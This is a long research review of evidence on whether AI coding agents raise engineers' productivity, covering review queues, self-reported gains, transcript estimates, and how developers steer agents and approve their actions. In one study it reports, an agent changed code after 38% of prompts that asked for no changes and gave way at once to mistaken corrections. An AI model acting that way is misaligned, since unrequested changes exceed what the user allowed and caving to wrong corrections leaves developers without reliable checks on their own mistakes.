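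Review can slow down because there is more to read. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed had a single senior colleague who could approve changes, and that colleague could look at the work about once a week. On such a team, writing code faster only makes the queue longer. But a longer queue doesn't explain why reviewers would ask for more changes to each pull request, since hurried reviewers should, if anything, ask for fewer.

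Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, makes this point and argues that the drafts have got worse, since pull requests didn't get any larger. Chen and Stratton's account allows for this, because their model lets AI change the quality of code as well as its quantity. But if the drafts are worse, a firm that hires more reviewers would be addressing the wrong problem.

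Evidence from other settings that agents write poorer drafts is mixed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9% of merged agent-written pull requests on GitHub needed no revision, compared with 58.5% of merged pull requests written by people. That gap is far too small to explain a doubling of requested changes, although it leaves out rejected pull requests and comes from early agents in a different setting.

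*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed counter-evidence. Its first author also led the study of Cursor in open-source projects. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

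He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They drew about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, and the company didn't revert them more often after merging. The delay seems to come from reviewers having too much to read, or from code that takes longer to understand, rather than from authors redoing bad work. However, the labelled pull requests aren't a random sample, and engineers may have given agents the safer jobs.

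Both studies may be right about the firms they cover. He and colleagues studied a company that was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. In an average firm, engineers may check agents' drafts less before sending them to a colleague. Before agents, the engineer who built the export button would have tried it herself and fixed what she noticed before review. If she now forwards the agent's draft unread, her reviewer will ask for more changes even when the agent codes as well as she does. Neither study can show whether checking has shifted to reviewers in this way.

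Firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, as Pipeline Mag suggests. If a company starts to require a senior engineer's signature on every change, reviews will slow down whatever the quality of the code. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of rules that spread through the whole industry at once, but not of rules that a firm introduced because it had adopted agents. He and colleagues' comparison is more useful here, because two pull requests by the same author in the same month should usually face the same rules, and the AI-written one still took longer. Stricter rules therefore probably don't explain the whole delay, although a firm could reserve its strictest rules for agents' work. They could still account for part of the 49%.

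Some of the missing output may be unrelated to review. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper, suggested that engineers might spend the time they save on tests or on cleaning up old code, and that many companies use AI for low-risk chores instead of the features customers are waiting for. Code can also get stuck in automated testing. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, cites figures from CircleCI, which runs such tests for software teams. Test runs rose by 59%, while runs on the main version of the code, which teams start after merging, fell by 7% at the median team. The success rate dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Agents run tests repeatedly as they work, so many of the failures may just be drafts in progress, but that doesn't as easily explain the fall in runs on the main version.

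### Whether AI review or new ways of working could remove the limit

If people can't read the code fast enough, AI could review it instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge through a team, and that compulsory human review only creates the next bottleneck. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub's Copilot has already carried out more than 60 million reviews, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub.

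The company that He and colleagues studied came to rely heavily on AI review. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company merged the extra code and later reversed a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Engineers didn't follow AI-written changes with a bug fix unusually often. So a company can merge more code despite a shortage of reviewers. He and colleagues had no issue-tracking data, so they couldn't tell whether the company delivered more finished work. They also note that their measures would miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

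Getting around the queue didn't shorten it. Pull requests that received a proper human review never got back to their earlier speed.

A small test at Jellyfish shows how easily the effect of AI review can be overstated. After the company turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, the number of pull requests more than doubled, their size fell by 82%, and there were 39% fewer requests for changes. Smaller pull requests are easier to check. But if the changes in number and size are both averages, twice as many pull requests at a fifth of the size add up to less code than before. Jellyfish also sells measurements of engineering teams, so it has an interest in the result.

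AI review should work best on errors of execution, such as an export that crashes. A reviewing agent is no more likely than the coding agent to know an unwritten rule about phone numbers. *The End of Code Review* makes its economic case for routine changes, which depend less on unwritten knowledge. Osmani would decide case by case, according to how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. The export button looks like a routine change, but it is less so when judged by the damage a failure would do.

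Even perfect AI review would remove only one of the human stages. In the earlier example, ten times the code became 1.26 times the output one stage up and 1.10 times two stages up. If AI took over the first of those stages completely and passed on everything it received, output at the second would rise from 1.10 to 1.26 times, still far below ten. Much larger gains would require automating the remaining stages too, or giving people more time for them.

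MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports the GitHub study researchers' view that better AI will be able to address the bottlenecks. The trend partly supports this, since each generation of tools has entered the hierarchy at a higher stage. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the losses are a fundamental limit or a sign that organisations haven't adapted yet. History gives some reason to think it is the second. He and colleagues point to the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and trained people in new skills.

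There is little direct evidence on reorganising work around coding agents. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which some learned how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, many of them in product development. This suggests that firms miss opportunities others have already found, but finding a new use for AI does not by itself produce a product that sells.

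A better process wouldn't remove every limit. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised an engineer's pull requests by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in the company's older projects. Old code is hard to change for reasons that faster review can't fix. And if users' attention is what limits the app stores, shipping faster will mostly give the same users more apps to choose from.

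## What engineers say they gain, and estimates from their transcripts

Counts of merged pull requests and finished issues measure how much work was completed, but not its value. Researchers therefore ask engineers, who have some idea of that value, or use transcripts of their sessions to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Both methods give much larger gains than the trials and merge counts do, partly because engineers who have agents take on different work.

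### A tenfold speed gain that costs two hours

Suppose the engineer who built the export button works 40 hours a week, and one week she has an agent build some dashboards about how shops use the application. The dashboards take her four hours instead of the 40 they would have taken by hand, and they are about as useful as two hours of her main work. She finished them ten times faster, but she gave up four hours of her main work for something only as useful as two hours of it.

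If she spends the other 36 hours on her main work without AI, her output for the week would take 76 hours by hand. She could truthfully tell a survey that AI made her 1.9 times as fast. But that output is worth only 38 hours of her main work, so her value gain is 0.95, a small loss.

METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, calls such a job a "Cadillac task", meaning one that somebody does only because AI has made it cheap and that is worth much less than the time it seems to save. The note compares the value gain with two speed gains. Old tasks are the ones a person would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones she chooses once she has it:

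speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 1.33. Her new tasks would have taken twelve hours by hand, a speed gain of 1.5. METR measures the value of a day as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, which gives a value gain of 1.41. In a second version, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

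| Gain | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gain on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value gain | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed gain on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

The first figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the tasks that have become faster. The last is too high because it counts hours she would never have spent. The gap between the figures widens the more AI speeds up some tasks and not others, so asking engineers how much faster they are becomes a worse guide to value as agents improve.

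The dashboards are an exception to the rule, because her old tasks take no longer than before but her value gain is still below 1. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a person who picks tasks to get the most value from a fixed number of hours, and such a person wouldn't spend four hours on something worth two hours. Real engineers might, because they overestimate how useful the dashboards will be or because they overestimate how much time the agent saves, as developers did in METR's first trial. They may also accept a week of less valuable work in order to learn the tool.

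Work that would take too long without AI can also be very valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but this estimate greatly overstates their value because nobody would have spent four years on them.

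### What 349 technical workers reported

METR asked technical workers about both kinds of gain between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Their median estimate of their speed gain was 3 times. For value, METR asked the question in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI
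- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The three medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When asked with a single wording, respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

The speed estimates were higher than the value estimates, as METR had predicted, but by less than it expected. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed gain of 3.9, even if the rest of their work is no faster and the website is barely useful. Either few respondents had such weeks, or many left such projects out when they estimated their speed.

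The sample is weak. METR found people mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. It suspects that people who finish a long survey have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on it. It paid about 70% of respondents, an average of $200 each, which may have brought in some who had no strong opinion. Only a quarter of respondents were software engineers, so the medians may not describe engineers well.

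METR also checked whether respondents' answers agreed with each other. It dropped 10 of the original 359 respondents for repeated contradictions, and the remaining answers were moderately consistent. However, answers to two related questions differed by a meaningful amount. Someone who says that, without AI, they would have needed two months to match last month's value should also say they would have produced about half of it last month. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak support because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and because employers get most of the value.

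A respondent's answers can be consistent and still all contain the same error. The recollection of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed that spring, but those developers were actually 19% slower with AI. If the survey's respondents overestimate 2026 by the same factor, the true figure behind their median of 2 times would be about 1.3. This adjustment is crude because the trial studied experts on large, familiar projects, and people may have become better at judging agents since then.

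METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a value gain of at least ten times on two or more of the questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity, not in value. It had too little information about the other two.

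METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They know the first trial's results, so they may have corrected for overconfidence, or overcorrected. Their work may also give them fewer opportunities to use agents well. METR leans towards the first explanation. If it is right, the other respondents would presumably have given lower answers too if they had thought about the trial first.

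### Estimates from transcripts and pull requests

A saved session shows what an agent did and when the person was typing, so it avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. It doesn't show how long the work would have taken by hand, but an AI model can estimate that. In November 2025, Anthropic did this for 100,000 conversations with its Claude chatbot. It combined a fivefold speedup on typical requests with the share of work that people use Claude for, and concluded that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. METR objects in its note that people bring Claude the requests it handles well. Someone who gets one kind of memo written five times as fast may still write most memos at the old speed.

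METR's Amy Deng applied a similar method to coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026. One AI model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Deng told the second model to count failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero. She measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave time-savings factors of between 1.5 and 13 for the seven people.

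Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the true gain, for several reasons:

- Some of the work was only worth doing because it was cheap. Of eight pull requests that one person assessed, 3.5 (one counted as half) wouldn't have existed without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand.
- In most of the 34 cases where Deng had a human estimate to compare, the model's was higher. The two usually differed by no more than a factor of two or three.
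- The model imagined a generic experienced engineer, but people mostly do what they specialise in, and do it faster than that.
- The transcripts leave out meetings and everything else that people did without Claude Code.

These corrections can greatly reduce a large gain. Suppose someone works ten times as fast with the agent, uses it for half the day, and works at the usual speed for the rest. If 47% of the time the agent's work would have taken by hand was for tasks with no value, the tenfold gain falls to 5.3, or about 3.2 over the whole day. Counting those tasks as worthless is too harsh, but the example doesn't correct for the model's high estimates either.

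Deng's way of measuring working time also has a flaw that matters more when engineers leave agents alone. If an engineer spends 25 minutes reading an agent's finished work on GitHub without typing a message, the method counts none of that time, but it counts a ten-second instruction as ten minutes. It may therefore overstate the gain for engineers who review carefully and understate it for those who send one instruction and come back much later.

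The person with the largest saving averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running several agents may have produced the bigger saving, which would support the earlier point that trials timing one task at a time miss part of the gain. But that person may instead have had more work that suited agents. Deng adds that the tasks people fit in by running agents in parallel may be among the less valuable ones.

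Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the same idea to finished code. It studied 41 people with permission to change OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would have needed to write exactly that change without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate, split it evenly over the days the contributor made commits for that pull request, and totaled each person's hours for each day.

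| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025* | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026* | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

*Part of the quarter only.

No one can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so the rise in such days from 2% to 8% in a year suggests that AI is doing more. The starting figure is uncertain because 2% of 101 days is only two days. Most of the increase came after December 2025, when the share was 1%, so the change may be more recent and steeper than the yearly comparison suggests.

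The method can assign more than 24 hours of work to a single day even without AI. An engineer might think about a change for a week and commit it all on Friday, and the method would assign the whole week's work to that day. This could explain a few of the days in the table, but probably not an eightfold increase within half a year unless people's habits also changed.

The size of the gain is much less certain than the trend. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so many of the days above 24 hours could drop below 24 if the estimates are too high. Epoch AI had no human estimates to compare with, and points out that METR's 34 human estimates don't validate its own version. It calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently. If agents write longer code for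 the same feature, the models may also add hours for that, though Epoch AI told them to judge difficulty instead of length. Even in the last quarter, 75% of the days held less than 12 hours' worth of merged work. The 8% are exceptional days and don't show how much faster these people are on average.

### What AI companies' own staff report

The largest self-reported gains come from people who build the models. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more. They said 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't otherwise have happened.

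By March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated producing about 4 times as much as without AI. Because the poll asked about the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, the answers should measure the speed gain on old tasks, which is below the value gain according to METR's inequality. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would put their answers above the value gain. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4 times, partly because of METR's findings on self-estimates.

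Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the 4x figure could mean if taken literally. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's strongest model that spring. On one reading, Anthropic would do equally well if it lost its AI tools but each technical employee could work four hours for every hour they work now. A company with that advantage should be making much faster progress.

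In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic acknowledged the fourfold productivity figure but estimated that the gain had less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic argues that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or around 40-fold. Under another formula, which weights labour at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45, a 3.5-fold gain would be enough, so staff who really were four times as productive would already have more than doubled the pace. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it has a good reason to expect such a small effect.

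In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported that the model had made several major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still found no sustained doubling of the pace that could be credited to AI. It does mention early signs of possible acceleration and notes that its measures lag.

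OpenAI's September report uses activity records instead of a staff survey. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot over that time, and calls such figures easy to gather but hard to interpret. Like a count of pull requests, they don't measure useful results, since spending is a cost and an experiment may teach nothing.

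Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, tried to get from activity to value. He started with Anthropic's report that its engineers merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which Anthropic itself calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If researchers spend a share β of their time on code before AI, and AI multiplies the code by M and helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

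gain in research output = M^β

If they spend half their time on code, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa then varied σ, which describes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, as in the GitHub study's model. The gain stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

The answer is stable because researchers can move their time around. If extra code were of little use without more thinking, they would spend less time on code, so AI would have to speed up coding by far more than 8 times for total code output to reach 8 times its old level. At σ = 0.5, coding would be 23 times as fast and take up 17% of their time. At 0.25, the GitHub study's estimate, Kwa's equations imply that coding is about 270 times as fast and takes less than 2% of their time. The gain would still be about 2.5, but those figures are hard to believe. The GitHub formula gave much smaller gains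 because it kept human effort at each stage fixed, so the time saved on code was not spent on other stages.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, lower than the simple estimate of 2.8, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most. A gain of 1.3 times on work other than coding would raise the simple estimate to 3.2. But if AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough figure from METR's first trial, his range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

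The simple formula would give less than 2 only if more than half of the merged code were padding or Cadillac tasks. That is possible at a company where new tasks already made up 27% of the assisted work in August 2025 and staff have practically free access to the strongest models. Kwa thinks it is unlikely, but he assumes in his calculation that researchers spend their time where it is worth most. The engineer with the dashboards would raise M while lowering the value of her week, and Kwa expects such misjudgements to distort the figures more as agents get faster.

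## How engineers direct agents during interactive work

Saved sessions record both what the agent produced and what the person did while it worked. Researchers have analysed several hundred thousand sessions and found that people steer the agent a lot. It is harder to tell how much the steering improves the result, because people steer more on some jobs than on others and nobody sees how the same job would have gone without it.

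### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by having a model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attribute each one to the person or the agent. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. Sessions had roughly four exchanges, and people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

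The 70% figure probably overstates how much people control the result, because the model can only count decisions that are visible in the transcript. For example, an agent that includes customers' phone numbers in an export file has decided part of what the feature does. That decision may appear in the transcript as a single line of code listing the columns, which a model could easily classify as execution or miss.

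*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from developers of public GitHub projects who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. Developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters, so other people may object more or less often.

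Only 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions reached a commit. Agents rewrote some of the rest, but the person discarded most of it. That isn't necessarily wasteful, since the engineer may have written only one sentence to request the draft.

### Expertise and how sessions end

If steering matters, people who know the subject should get better results. To test this, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who can't program can count as an expert if he knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

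A separate classifier, also a model reading the transcript, judged whether the person had achieved their goal. Anthropic called a success "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
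| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These figures compare sessions from the same month and broad occupation group, with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate.

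Knowledgeable users may well rescue sessions by catching mistakes, but the way Anthropic rated expertise would produce part of the gap in success anyway. Suppose two equally knowledgeable engineers each have an agent that keeps failing a test because it is editing the wrong settings file. One is watching and points it to the right file, while the other is on the phone until the agent gives up. The first engineer's correction makes her look more expert and also makes her session succeed. Over many such pairs, rated expertise would predict success even though the two groups knew the same amount.

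Two other parts of the method also favour experts. First, Claude considered what users asked it to verify when it rated their expertise, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to end up with passing tests, which count as hard evidence of success. Second, a complaint from the user counts as a sign of trouble. An expert who objects to a small flaw can push her session into the troubled group, while a novice who doesn't notice the flaw stays out of it, so the experts' troubled sessions may have been milder. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove these effects, because they come from the ratings. Rating expertise from the first prompt alone, before the user has corrected anything, would avoid most of them.

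Experts also seemed to get more work out of each prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. But after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Those factors therefore account for most of the raw difference.

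The comparison between occupations is cleaner, because Anthropic inferred a person's job from clues such as file names and vocabulary, not from who corrected whom. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by software workers ended in verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. A background in programming seems to matter little for whether a session appears to end well. But if a shop manager built the export button and confirmed that it worked, the session would count as a verified success even though the export included phone numbers.

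### Developers under observation in 2025

Researchers who watch a few people work can see things that a transcript leaves out, such as whether anyone read the code. Chen and colleagues recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent. Each student had 40 minutes to do a task with Copilot and another 40 minutes to do a task of the same type with OpenHands, an open-source agent. The students solved 25% of the Copilot tasks and 60% of the OpenHands tasks.

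Students who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, or 27.9 minutes counting the agent's own working time. This comparison is rough because it is based on only about five successful students with Copilot and twelve with the agent.

Chen and colleagues chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone, which suggests that the students' feedback helped the agent solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. But nobody ran OpenHands alone on the same tasks as a control, and an agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt.

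Of the 20 students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). One said Copilot's bad code and errors had helped them follow the changes. Another, surprised by ten new files, asked the agent whether it could have written something simpler. A user who doesn't understand what an agent has done is also less able to correct it. Although the students solved more tasks with the agent, they tended to prefer to keep using Copilot.

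For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects the developers had already contributed to. Some asked the agent to solve the whole issue. Others divided the issue into parts and moved on to the next part only when they were satisfied with the last. Working in parts took an average of 11 prompts per issue, compared with seven for handing over the whole issue. The researchers counted an issue as solved if the developer was satisfied enough with the code to submit it, in some cases pending final tests or configuration.

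| What the developer did | Success when they did | Success when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in steps instead of handing over the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge that wasn't in the issue | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% | 33% |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% | 60% |

Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample is small. Only seven of the counted issues fall in the group without expert knowledge, and two more successes would have raised that group's success rate from 29% to 57%.

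The developers also chose their own approach. One who had used Cursor before said they let the agent handle self-contained issues alone and guided it through those that touched many parts of the code. If the others did the same, the people working in steps took on the harder issues, and the table understates the advantage of working that way. But the developers who worked in steps also read the existing code more often (on 83% of issues, compared with 60%) and gave the agent more of their own knowledge, so they might have done better with either approach.

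Developers included expert knowledge in 49% of the prompts that asked for new code and 65% of those that asked the agent to refine code it had already written. For the 12 participants in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%. This fits the idea that people often can't say in advance what an agent needs to know. Seeing a first attempt presumably reminded participants of conventions they hadn't thought to mention.

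The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for changes. When a developer told it that a change was wrong, it tended to give way at once, which made some developers trust it less. An agent that does this can't protect developers from their own mistaken corrections. One developer avoided the problem by asking questions, such as whether a change had drawbacks. They solved the issue and also discovered a related problem in the code.

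*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes similar habits among experienced developers, based on observations of 13 at work and a survey of 99. They planned before the agent started and validated everything it produced, rather than "vibe coding", which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully. They found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones, and enjoyed using agents as long as the developers stayed in control.

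### What has changed since 2025

The agents that Chen and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues studied ran on Claude 3.7 and 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The finding on complex tasks is out of date, because by October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Working in steps probably has less of an advantage now too, because an agent that usually gets its first attempt right leaves fewer mistakes to catch between steps. Nobody seems to have used current models to repeat Kumar and colleagues' comparison.

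Developers now write much less code themselves. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, but the developers were still steering the agent, pushing back about as often as those who wrote some of the code.

Having the agent write all the code may lead to worse results. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of security flaw, on the code before and after each commit. Commits from sessions in which the agent wrote practically everything added 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the person wrote it all. The agent-written sessions also cost about three times as much per committed line as the shared ones and took about twice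 as long. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that developers who wrote some code by hand succeeded more often. The choice of project could explain both findings, though, since people may write code themselves on the projects they know best or care about most and let the agent do everything on a weekend experiment.

### From approving each step to interrupting

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before each action that could change something, so even a short job could require dozens of approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people relied less on manual approval as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without it in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose over the same range, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets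 this to mean that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but users who interrupt more often don't necessarily steer the agent as much as they did before. A newcomer who is asked to approve each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, without interrupting it. Suppose five actions in a turn need approval and she refuses 3% of requests, the average that Anthropic later reported. If her refusals are random, she refuses at least one action in about 14% of turns, which is more often than the experienced user interrupts.

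However, many of those approvals and refusals may be worth little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. To see how carefully people read them, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced the text of one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. In the check-in model, this means the chance that a look catches an error fell by more than two-thirds within one session.

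The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to promote the automatic check that replaces these requests. Engineers protecting their own projects may do better than 17%, but there is less reason to think they would avoid the decline.

Users looked much harder at plans than at permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval and 3% of the permission requests. Part of the difference is that most commands are harmless, while a plan invites comment, and rejecting one may mean asking for a single change. Still, people step in more often at the planning stage, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix.

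On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would probably allow an agent to write an export file containing phone numbers, because writing the file breaks nothing. Users on these settings therefore steer mainly through plans, interruptions and comments on what the agent has done.

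In the February report, users most often interrupted agents to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Agents most often stopped on their own to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and 13% of the time they stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

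The two main sources differ on how far users can rely on agents to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, while in SWE-chat users interrupted more often than the agent asked. Both studied Claude Code, but with different users and in different months. Even if agents ask often, they can ask only about what they recognise as uncertain. An agent that takes "export the orders" to mean every column of the table may see nothing to ask about.

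Anthropic's own staff needed to step in less as the agent improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Better models may not explain all of the change, because the staff also gained four months of practice.

### Benchmarks with a simulated user

Researchers cannot rerun a real session with a better agent or a less attentive user. Benchmarks can be rerun, but most give the agent a complete task description and grade only the final code. In 2026, several research groups added a simulated user, a language model that plays a developer and comments on the work.

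In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) ran 75 tasks from existing benchmarks in two versions. In one, the agent got complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the code after each round and gradually revealed the remaining requirements.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with gradual instructions | Increase in cost |
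|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 2.1 times |

Raghavendra and colleagues examined 287 failed runs. About a third of the causes they identified were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never carried out. A further 12% were requirements that the tests checked but the simulator left out, so the true gap is probably a little smaller than the table shows.

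An engineer who knows everything she wants should therefore write it all down at the start. The simulated user knows every requirement from the beginning and holds most of them back, but a real engineer often discovers a requirement by looking at the first version. Her alternative to correcting the agent is a vague request with no follow-up, a condition the experiment did not include.

Working from the vague request alone, the strongest models wrote first plans that covered more than 80% of the eventual goals, though the model that graded the plans may have scored them too high. Almost all the solutions that passed covered at least 90% of the goals. An agent can evidently guess most of what a developer wants, but its solution would rarely pass unless the developer told it the rest.

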